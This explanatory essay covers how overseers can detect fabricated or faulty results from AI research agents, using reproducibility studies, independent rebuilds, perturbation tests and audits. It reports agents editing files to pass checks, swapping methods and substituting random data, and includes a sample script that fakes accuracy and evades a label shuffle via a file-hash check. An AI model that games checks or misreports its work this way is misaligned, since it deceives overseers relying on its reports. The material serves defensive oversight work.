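In a second study, the agent could see the published results, but the grading was stricter. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, chose 20 papers based on SEER, a large American cancer registry. They split the papers' findings into 2,190 claims, such as a mean age at diagnosis of 63 for women with a rare breast cancer. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol received each paper, the data and the registry's manuals, wrote its own analysis and reported the results.

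A language model then judged the agent's report on each claim. It checked whether the report contained the result and whether the method suited the claim, with the right patients, years, definitions and denominators. It also looked for signs that the agent had remembered, copied or looked up the published answer. If the method was invalid or unclear, or the answer came from the paper, the claim counted as not reproduced even if the number matched exactly. An exact match alone did not count as evidence of copying.

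For claims that passed, a program compared the numbers. Numbers that differed by up to 5% counted as reproduced, and those that differed by up to 10% counted as close. For the mean age of 63, anything from about 60 to 66 would normally count as reproduced, but a 63 calculated from the wrong years would get no credit.

The agent reproduced 1,694 claims (77.4%) and came close on another 76 (3.5%). The share reproduced ranged from 53% to 99.5% between papers. Tightening the tolerance to 1% would lower the share for numerical claims from 76.6% to 57.6%. The remaining 420 claims failed for these reasons:

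| Cause | Claims |
|---|---|
| Missing or revised data | 251 |
| Mistakes by the agent | 48 |
| Method not described in enough detail | 47 |
| Original software unavailable | 28 |
| Suspected errors in the grading | 20 |
| Unknown | 26 |

Most of the failures are weak evidence against the original papers. The registry has changed over the years, for instance by dropping Detroit from its standard releases in 2022, so a later analyst may not have the same patients. Preparing the available data also took considerable human effort. With help from experts, the researchers assembled 39 tables with about 198 million rows, along with 40 manuals and other documents.

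Isolation would close a gap in the grading. The judge reads the agent's report but doesn't run the code or inspect all of it, so it can detect copying only if it is evident from the report. An agent that tried many versions until one matched, then described that version accurately, would get full credit.

In another test, Liu and colleagues left the published findings out of the instructions. They gave two agents each paper's research question, the data and the manuals, then compared the resulting 40 reports with the papers. Of the 39 reports that covered a comparable period, none contradicted its paper's central conclusion. This is encouraging, but avoiding a contradiction is easier than matching the numbers, and some of the papers are so well known that their conclusions may have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote half of the reports, also judged the comparison.

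### Checking the explanation as well as the code

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a checking tool on Claude Code and applied it to 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts responsible for it. In ten projects, an AI agent had tried to replicate a known finding, and in ten more it had explored an open question. Human researchers had produced the other ten.

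The tool runs the code and checks whether the work followed its plan and whether the results support the conclusions. To test reproducibility, an agent in a fresh session repeats the experiment from the plan and code without seeing the report. This falls between a re-run and a full reimplementation, because the agent has the original code. Another agent then tests whether the finding holds for a different model, new data or a related task, which is closer to a test of replicability.

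In one project, the original agent reported a score of 0.66 for how well its explanation matched the network's behaviour. It had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it. A second agent followed the written instructions, used all the examples and got 0.72. Re-running the original code would have returned 0.66. In another project, the results were reported as "strongly" supporting the hypothesis, although the proposed mechanism retained −4.2% of the network's original performance on the task.

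More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The first figure is less bad than it sounds, because the tool ran three times on each project and a single failure in any run counted. Some failures were also early coding errors that the original agent later fixed.

Human experts found 87 problems in the same projects. The tool found 67 of these and another 51 that the experts missed. One of the 20 problems that only the experts found was a figure of +0.13 that the report presented as an average over all the tasks, although it came from a single translation task. The experts were three of the study's researchers, with one assigned to each project, so a second reader might have caught more. They took 2.2 hours per project on average. The tool usually took under 30 minutes for projects by AI agents and about an hour for those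 by humans.

Bai and colleagues also report that, in early tests, the agent they used for the re-run sometimes edited the original files to make a check pass, although its instructions forbade this, and sometimes changed code it was supposed to copy exactly. They restricted its access to the files and used version control to catch changes. An overseer who delegates even a simple re-run to an agent should do the same, because the agent may otherwise repair a broken submission and report that it worked.

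### What a match proves

A match between independently written programs is much stronger evidence than a successful re-run. The earlier invented example had 1,000 reports, of which 200 were fabricated. If a rebuild matches 60% of the honest reports and 5% of the fabricated ones, then 480 honest reports and 10 fabricated ones match. A match therefore lowers the chance of fabrication from 20% to about 2%, whereas a successful re-run lowered it only to 13%.

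The 5% figure is based on the assumption that a rebuild rarely repeats the original's error. If 25% of the fabricated reports matched, the chance of fabrication after a match would be about 9%. The result therefore depends heavily on how often errors coincide, and separately written programs can still make the same errors.

To measure how often independently written programs fail on the same input, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote their own version of a missile-launch program. This time AI agents wrote the versions, using 23 language models and three programming languages. The researchers ran 48 of these programs on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent.

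Many of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Suppose two points are 4 units apart and the third is half a unit above their midpoint. All three fit inside a circle with a radius of 2. The faulty programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which has a radius of 4.25. If the given circle had a radius of 3, they would all wrongly output that the points don't fit.

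Using different agents helped less than one might hope, since in 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Still, more than half of the 48 programs made no errors, and a majority vote among three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues tested only one program, so the overlap may be quite different for data analysis. A fresh session with the same model, as in Bai and colleagues' tool, would presumably share more tendencies with the first session than a different model would.

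Comparing two programs can't reveal an error in something they share. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite-catalogue project in which both checking programs imported the same set of status codes. The researchers had inferred the codes' meanings from the data and got some wrong, so both programs repeated the errors. The researchers discovered this only when they went back over the data because the results "felt thin", and then read the catalogue's own definitions.

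Shared data cause the same problem. If an agent invents a dataset and submits it with the paper, a faithful reimplementation will reproduce the paper's averages from the invented records. The overseer should therefore get the data from the original source where possible. A rebuild that follows the written description will also reproduce any flaw in the described method. A faithful rebuild of the debt study, for example, would keep its disputed weighting.

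### What a mismatch leaves open

A mismatch is much weaker evidence. With the first set of invented figures, 510 of the 1,000 rebuilds fail to match, and 320 of those are of honest reports. A mismatch therefore raises the chance of fabrication from 20% to about 37%, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation.

The newer analysis isn't necessarily better, either. Liu and colleagues had agents change individual choices in 579 findings that they had fully reproduced. A language model judged that at least one change would seriously affect a conclusion for 55 of these findings. In a study of bone cancer, one agent defined the disease by the tumour's location in the body, which added 3,974 records and changed the result from no significant improvement in survival to a significant one. A medical expert considered the original definition more defensible. The expert reviewed ten such cases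 in all and found none that clearly overturned a conclusion, though one needed further study.

To find out which analysis is wrong, the overseer can have both programs print the number of records left after each filter and look for the first count that differs. Suppose both programs load 1,000 patients, but after removing incomplete records one has 940 and the other has 600. The overseer then needs to read only that filter in each program and compare it with the written method. If the method doesn't specify the filter, neither program is wrong on that point, and the agent should report both results.

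## One small repository put through eight checks

An overseer who can't run every check needs to know which faults each check exposes. The published cases don't settle this, because different researchers applied different checks to different papers. An invented example makes the comparison easier because only the fault changes.

Suppose an agent has built a classifier that separates complaints from other customer messages. According to its paper, the program trains on 8,000 labelled messages for about 20 minutes, then classifies 1,000 test messages and gets 855 right, an accuracy of 85.5%. Half the messages in each set are complaints, so guessing would score 50%. When the classifier is retrained with different random seeds, its accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

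Five versions of the repository all print 85.5%:

| Version | How the program gets 85.5% | What the described method achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Trains the classifier and tests it on all 1,000 messages | 85.5% on average |
| Hardcoded | Adds seeded noise to 0.85 | Unknown |
| Saved file | Loads a score that an older version of the code saved | 78% with the submitted code |
| Dropped items | Skips 200 long messages and gets 684 of the other 800 right | 68.4% of all the messages |
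| Best seed | Trains with the best of 20 seeds | 81.8% on average |

The hardcoded version works like the earlier scripts, with a seed of 42 and noise that has a standard deviation of one point.

### What each check should find

The table below gives the outcomes of eight checks, predicted from how each version works rather than measured in experiments. With new seeds, the overseer averages five runs and accepts a gap of up to two points. On fresh data, the limit is three points, because two sets of messages also differ by chance.

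| Check | Honest | Hardcoded | Saved file | Dropped items | Best seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain re-run | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Re-run with result files deleted | 85.5% | 85.5% | Caught: 78% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Five new seeds | About 85.5% | About 85% | Caught: 85.5% five times | About 85.5% | Caught: about 82% |
| Shuffled training labels | About 50% | Caught: about 85% | Caught: 85.5% | About 50% | About 50% |
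| Trusted evaluator with 2,000 fresh messages | About 85.5% | Caught: no classifier to score | Caught: about 78% | Caught: about 68% | 84–85.5% |
| Runtime and messages classified | 20 minutes, 1,000 | Caught: under a second, none | Caught: under a second, none | Caught: 20 minutes, 800 | 20 minutes, 1,000 |
| Tracing the number through the code | Leads to real predictions | Caught: leads to 0.85 | Caught: leads to a results file | Caught: leads to skipped errors | Leads to real predictions |
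| Full run log | One training run | Caught: no training run | Caught: score came from older code | One training run | Caught: 20 training runs |

The plain re-run catches none of the four faults. No other single check catches all four, but some pairs do. For example, counting the classified messages exposes the first three, and running the code with new seeds exposes the fourth.

Running the code with new seeds exposes the saved file but not the hardcoded value. Real training should give slightly different scores with different seeds, so the saved file's five identical scores suggest that no training took place. The hardcoded version adds its own variation, so its scores differ as real ones would, and the average of five draws will nearly always fall between 84.1% and 85.9%. An overseer who looked only at the average would pass both versions.

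Printing more digits would expose the hardcoded version, unless the agent rounded the value first. Its unrounded accuracy is 0.8549671, which would mean that the classifier got 854.97 messages right, when the count must be a whole number. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention GRIM, an existing check of this type, which tests whether a reported number is possible given the other numbers in the paper.

The best-seed version passes the trusted evaluator because its classifier really is better than average. Luck with a particular set of 1,000 messages can produce a standard deviation of at most about 1.2 points. The seeds vary by 2 points, so luck explains no more than about 37% of the variance (1.22² ÷ 2²). At least 63% of the chosen classifier's 3.7-point lead should therefore survive on fresh data:

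> 81.8 + 0.63 × 3.7 ≈ 84.1

Based on the trusted evaluator's results, a company that wants to use this particular classifier will get roughly the performance the paper reported, but a researcher who trains a new one by the same method should expect 81.8%, based on the runs with new seeds.

The run log doesn't show the dropped messages because the program catches each error and moves on, so the log records one training run that finished normally. To detect the gap, the platform has to count completed predictions itself rather than rely on the program's output, since a script can print "1,000 messages tested" after testing 800.

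Runtime can also reveal a swapped method. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to have AI agents take a machine-learning project from idea to paper. During long training runs, the coding agent often treated the delay as an error and looked for a different implementation. In one project, it rewrote the script around a simpler method after completing only 1% of the training steps. At other times it ran the code in a "sample" or "test" mode.

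The overseer can estimate a plausible runtime from the paper. If the classifier goes through its 8,000 messages three times and the chip handles 20 a second, training takes 24,000 ÷ 20 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes. A run that finishes in two minutes needs an explanation, which might be a faster chip.

Simple rules can do part of the code reading. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on preparing Earth-science data for AI agents, reports that after a download failed, agents filled variables named like model output with random numbers. The project's static checker now stops the program when it finds this pattern, and has already done so in practice. The project also bans synthetic substitutes, so a tool that can't reach its data has to return a failure that specifies what is missing. The checker would presumably stop the hardcoded version, but a rule for detecting random numbers would miss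 a typed-in 0.855.

### Tests that need no right answer

Shuffling the labels and changing the seed are both perturbation tests. They are useful because the overseer usually doesn't know the correct accuracy, but can often say how a given change should affect it.

Software testers have used this idea for decades. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed building new tests from ones a program has already passed. One of their examples is a faulty program that searches a sorted list by repeatedly halving it. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly finds 25 in sixth place on every run. But when it moves to the right half of the list, it skips one number too many, so it can't find 18 or 40. Searching for these neighbours of 25 exposes the bug.

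Other researchers have adapted the method to scientific software, as in *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing*, and to machine learning, as in Xie, Ho and colleagues' (2011) *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*. Many of these tests make a change that should not affect the result. Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing*, rearranged the pixels of every training and test image in the same way. The type of classifier they used for handwritten digits does not depend on pixel order, so its scores with and without the rearrangement should agree to within a millionth. Their tests caught 71% of the bugs they had planted across two image classifiers.

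That 71% is weak evidence about fabrication. A hardcoded 85.5% stays the same however the overseer rearranges the input, so it passes every test of this kind. To catch it, the overseer has to make a change that should alter the answer.

In *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, Jung and Chang (2026) used both types of change to detect wrong answers to mathematical word problems. One edit added a redundant clause, so the answer had to stay the same. The other altered a condition, for example by reversing a comparison, so the answer normally had to change. They explain that only the second edit can detect a model that ignores the new condition and repeats a memorised answer. In their evaluation, though, the first edit accounted for most of the detection and the second added little.

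The reverse should hold for hardcoded values, because an irrelevant clause can change a language model's answer but not a constant. The overseer still has to choose a change that should affect the result. Jung and Chang note that doubling a number in a word problem changes the answer only if the solution uses that number. Likewise, deleting ten of the 8,000 training messages might leave accuracy at 85.5% even if the code really trains and tests the classifier.

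### Shuffling the labels

Statisticians call label shuffling a permutation test. The overseer keeps the messages, reassigns their labels at random and retrains the classifier. According to *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017), this tests the hypothesis that the data and the labels are independent. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) reports that computational biologists have used the test extensively.

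A full test repeats the shuffle many times. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) calculates the p-value as the share of all possible label orders for which the retrained classifier scores at least as well as it did with the real labels. With 8,000 messages there are far too many orders to try, so the overseer would use a random sample. With nineteen shuffles plus the real order, the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, and the shuffles would take more than six hours at 20 minutes each.

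The overseer's question is simpler, so one shuffle is often enough. A genuine classifier may score noticeably above or below 50% if the random labels happen to line up with a real difference between the messages, but a score that stays at exactly 85.5% is much harder to explain by luck. The expected score also depends on how evenly the data is split between the labels. If 85% of the messages were complaints, a classifier that learned nothing could score 85% by labelling every message a complaint, and the test would be almost useless.

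The timing of the shuffle also matters. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) argues that the shuffle should cover the whole procedure, including training, and not just the evaluation. Suppose an agent's program secretly trains on the test answers. If the overseer shuffles the test labels after training, the score falls to about 50%, as it would without the leak. If the overseer shuffles all the labels before the program starts, the program learns the shuffled test answers too and scores well above 50%, which exposes the leak.

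For the best-seed version, the whole procedure includes the search through 20 seeds. On shuffled labels, the best of 20 runs would average about 53% even if the runs differed only by sampling error. But the agent submitted only the winning seed, so the overseer can't repeat the search and sees an ordinary 50%.

Shuffling labels is also more complicated when the data include several examples from the same person. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) deals with medical classifiers trained on some of each person's recordings and tested on others. Such a classifier can learn to recognise people instead of the disease. If each recording gets its own random label, this shortcut disappears and the score falls to chance. The paper therefore shuffles by person, giving all of someone's recordings the same new label. A classifier that recognises people can then still score well, and the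 shuffled score shows how much of the original accuracy the shortcut could explain. In the invented example, the overseer should shuffle by customer if some customers wrote several messages.

### Choosing the change after submission

An agent that expects a shuffle can prepare for it. The hardcoded script needs one extra condition:

```python
centre = 0.85 if file_hash("train.csv") == ORIGINAL else 0.50
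```

The program compares the training file's hash with the original's. If they differ, it prints a score near 50%. The fabrication now passes the label test even though it contains no classifier.

An overseer who picks the change after the agent has submitted the code is harder to fool, particularly if the change has many possible settings. One option is to flip a secret share *f* of the test labels, so that complaints become other messages and vice versa. An honest classifier then loses a share *f* of the messages it had right and gains the same share of the ones it had wrong:

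> new accuracy = 85.5% × (1 − *f*) + 14.5% × *f*

Flipping 10% should give about 78.4%, and flipping 30% about 64.2%. The script above would still print 85.5%, because it checks only the training file. If it checked the test file too, it would print about 50%.

An agent could still pass this test by submitting a file of 1,000 saved predictions and comparing them with whatever labels it finds, which would give the right answer for every value of *f*. Replacing some of the test messages would catch that, since the file has no predictions for the new ones. No single change catches every trick, so the overseer should draw from several and vary the choice between submissions.

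### How many numbers to check

A real paper reports far more than one number. The papers that Chen and colleagues checked with FabScore averaged about 48 claims, and at the overall fabrication rate of 21%, about ten of those would be fabricated. If the overseer picks five claims at random, the chance that at least one is fabricated is:

> 1 − (38/48 × 37/47 × 36/46 × 35/45 × 34/44) ≈ 71%

If only one of the 48 is fabricated, the chance is 5/48, or about 10%.

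| Claims checked | Chance of including a fabrication, 10 of 48 | Chance of including the fabrication, 1 of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 6% |
| 5 | 71% | 10% |
| 12 | 96% | 25% |
| 24 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

Checking a small sample of a paper's numbers is therefore a good way to find widespread problems, but it gives little evidence that any particular number is sound. If the paper's conclusion depends on one number, the overseer should check that number and a sample of the others.

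These percentages assume that the check detects every fabrication. If it detects only half of them, the 71% falls to 43%. Re-running the code would probably expose about a fifth of the fabrications in the FabScore study. If that were the only check, the chance of finding anything wrong among five claims would be about 19%.

The overseer can do better by grouping the claims by the script that produced them and picking one from each group. If six scripts produced eight numbers each and one script is a fake, this method is certain to include one of the fake script's numbers, whereas six claims picked at random have a 69% chance of including at least one.

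### The order of the checks

For the invented classifier, a sensible order starts with checks that need no computing:

| Step | Computing time | Overseer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the run log, if one exists | None | 5 minutes |
| Trace the number through the code | None | 10 minutes |
| Delete the result files and run once, recording the time and the number of predictions | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
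| Change an input chosen after submission and run again | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Run five new seeds | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Score the classifier on fresh data | A few minutes | Over 5 hours to label 2,000 messages |

The plain re-run is missing because the run without result files tests the same things and more. The overseer needs a plain re-run only if that run fails, to see whether a deleted file caused the failure.

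The check on fresh data comes last because labelling 2,000 messages at ten seconds each takes about five and a half hours. An overseer who expects many submissions for the same task should do it earlier, since the same labelled set can be used for all of them as long as it stays secret.

The checks with new seeds and fresh data would each wrongly flag the honest version about 3% of the time, so together they would give a false alarm in roughly one honest case in 20. A failed check is worth repeating with more seeds or more messages, because a wrong accusation is worse than the extra work.

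Longer experiments make the early steps more valuable. Reading a short script takes ten minutes whether training takes an hour or a week, but repeating a week of training with five new seeds would take five weeks. Chen and colleagues name long experiments as one reason FabScore left so many claims unverified. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls to language models and a separate budget for graphics chips. Someone overseeing projects on that scale can repeat only a few of the experiments, and has to use the log and the code to choose which ones.

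### Paying agents to pass

So far, the example has assumed that the agent's behaviour stays the same, but that changes if a company uses one of these checks to train its agents. If passing a re-run earns a reward, training should favour whatever passes most often, including fabrications that reproduce. This is an inference from how reward-based training works, and the numbers used here to illustrate it are invented.

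In the earlier example, 80% of reports are honest, 10% are reproducible fabrications and 10% are fabrications without working code. Their chances of passing a re-run are 85%, 99% and 5%, respectively. If each round of training makes a behaviour more or less common in proportion to its pass rate, the fabrications without working code almost vanish after one round. The reproducible ones grow from 10% of reports to about 13% after one round, 36% after ten and 73% after 20.

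The growth comes entirely from the gap between 85% and 99%. If the company helped its agents package honest code so that it also passed 99% of the time, this reward would no longer favour the fabrications. But companies are also likely to reward good results, which would favour the fabrications again, because honest experiments often give disappointing numbers and an agent can hardcode a good one.

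Selection can spread a flaw even without training, as Sakana AI's reuse of accepted kernels as examples showed.

Rewarding a stricter check would push agents towards the faults that check misses. If agents must also pass the label shuffle to earn a reward, the hardcoded and saved-file versions no longer earn it, but the dropped-items and best-seed versions still do. The table of eight checks therefore gives a rough forecast of which faults each reward would encourage.

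The same concern applies to Chen and colleagues' proposal to use fabrication rates as a training signal. The chosen version of FabScore found at most about half of the confirmed fabrications in the comparison with Codex, and training would not penalise the ones it misses. The proposal still has merit. FabScore judges each claim separately, so an agent could learn which part of its work was at fault, and people confirmed 98.6% of the fabrications that the chosen version reported. Penalising those should discourage careless placeholders, which seem to be common.

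The 98.6% precision would also fall if the training worked. At a fabrication rate of 21%, FabScore would raise about 2,120 flags per 10,000 claims, of which about 30 would be false. Suppose training cuts the true rate to 1%, and FabScore finds half of the 100 remaining fabrications and wrongly flags honest claims as often as before. It would then raise about 50 correct flags and 38 false ones, so nearly half of the penalties would fall on honest work.

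An agent could also reduce its fabrication rate by making fewer checkable claims. Jung and Chang faced a similar problem, because a system can raise the accuracy of the answers it gives by declining hard questions. They required that the number of correct answers out of all the questions not fall. A company could likewise reward verified results as a share of everything it asked the agent to deliver, so that a missing result counts against the agent.

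The company could also audit some reports and penalize fabrication. Suppose that passing a re-run earns one point, and that the company audits 10% of the passing reports with a check that catches 90% of fabrications. If getting caught only forfeits the reward, a reproducible fabrication earns 0.90 points on average, while honest work earns 0.85. Each point of penalty on top of the lost reward lowers the average for fabrication by about 0.09, so a penalty of more than about 0.6 points would make honesty the better choice. If honest attempts succeed only 30% of the time because the task is hard, the penalty has to be nearly seven points.

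These audits deter only the faults they can detect. To find out whether agents are learning to avoid the checks, the company can keep one check, such as a secret trusted evaluator, out of the reward. If the pass rate rises on the rewarded checks but stays flat or falls on the secret one, the agents have probably become better at passing checks without becoming more honest.
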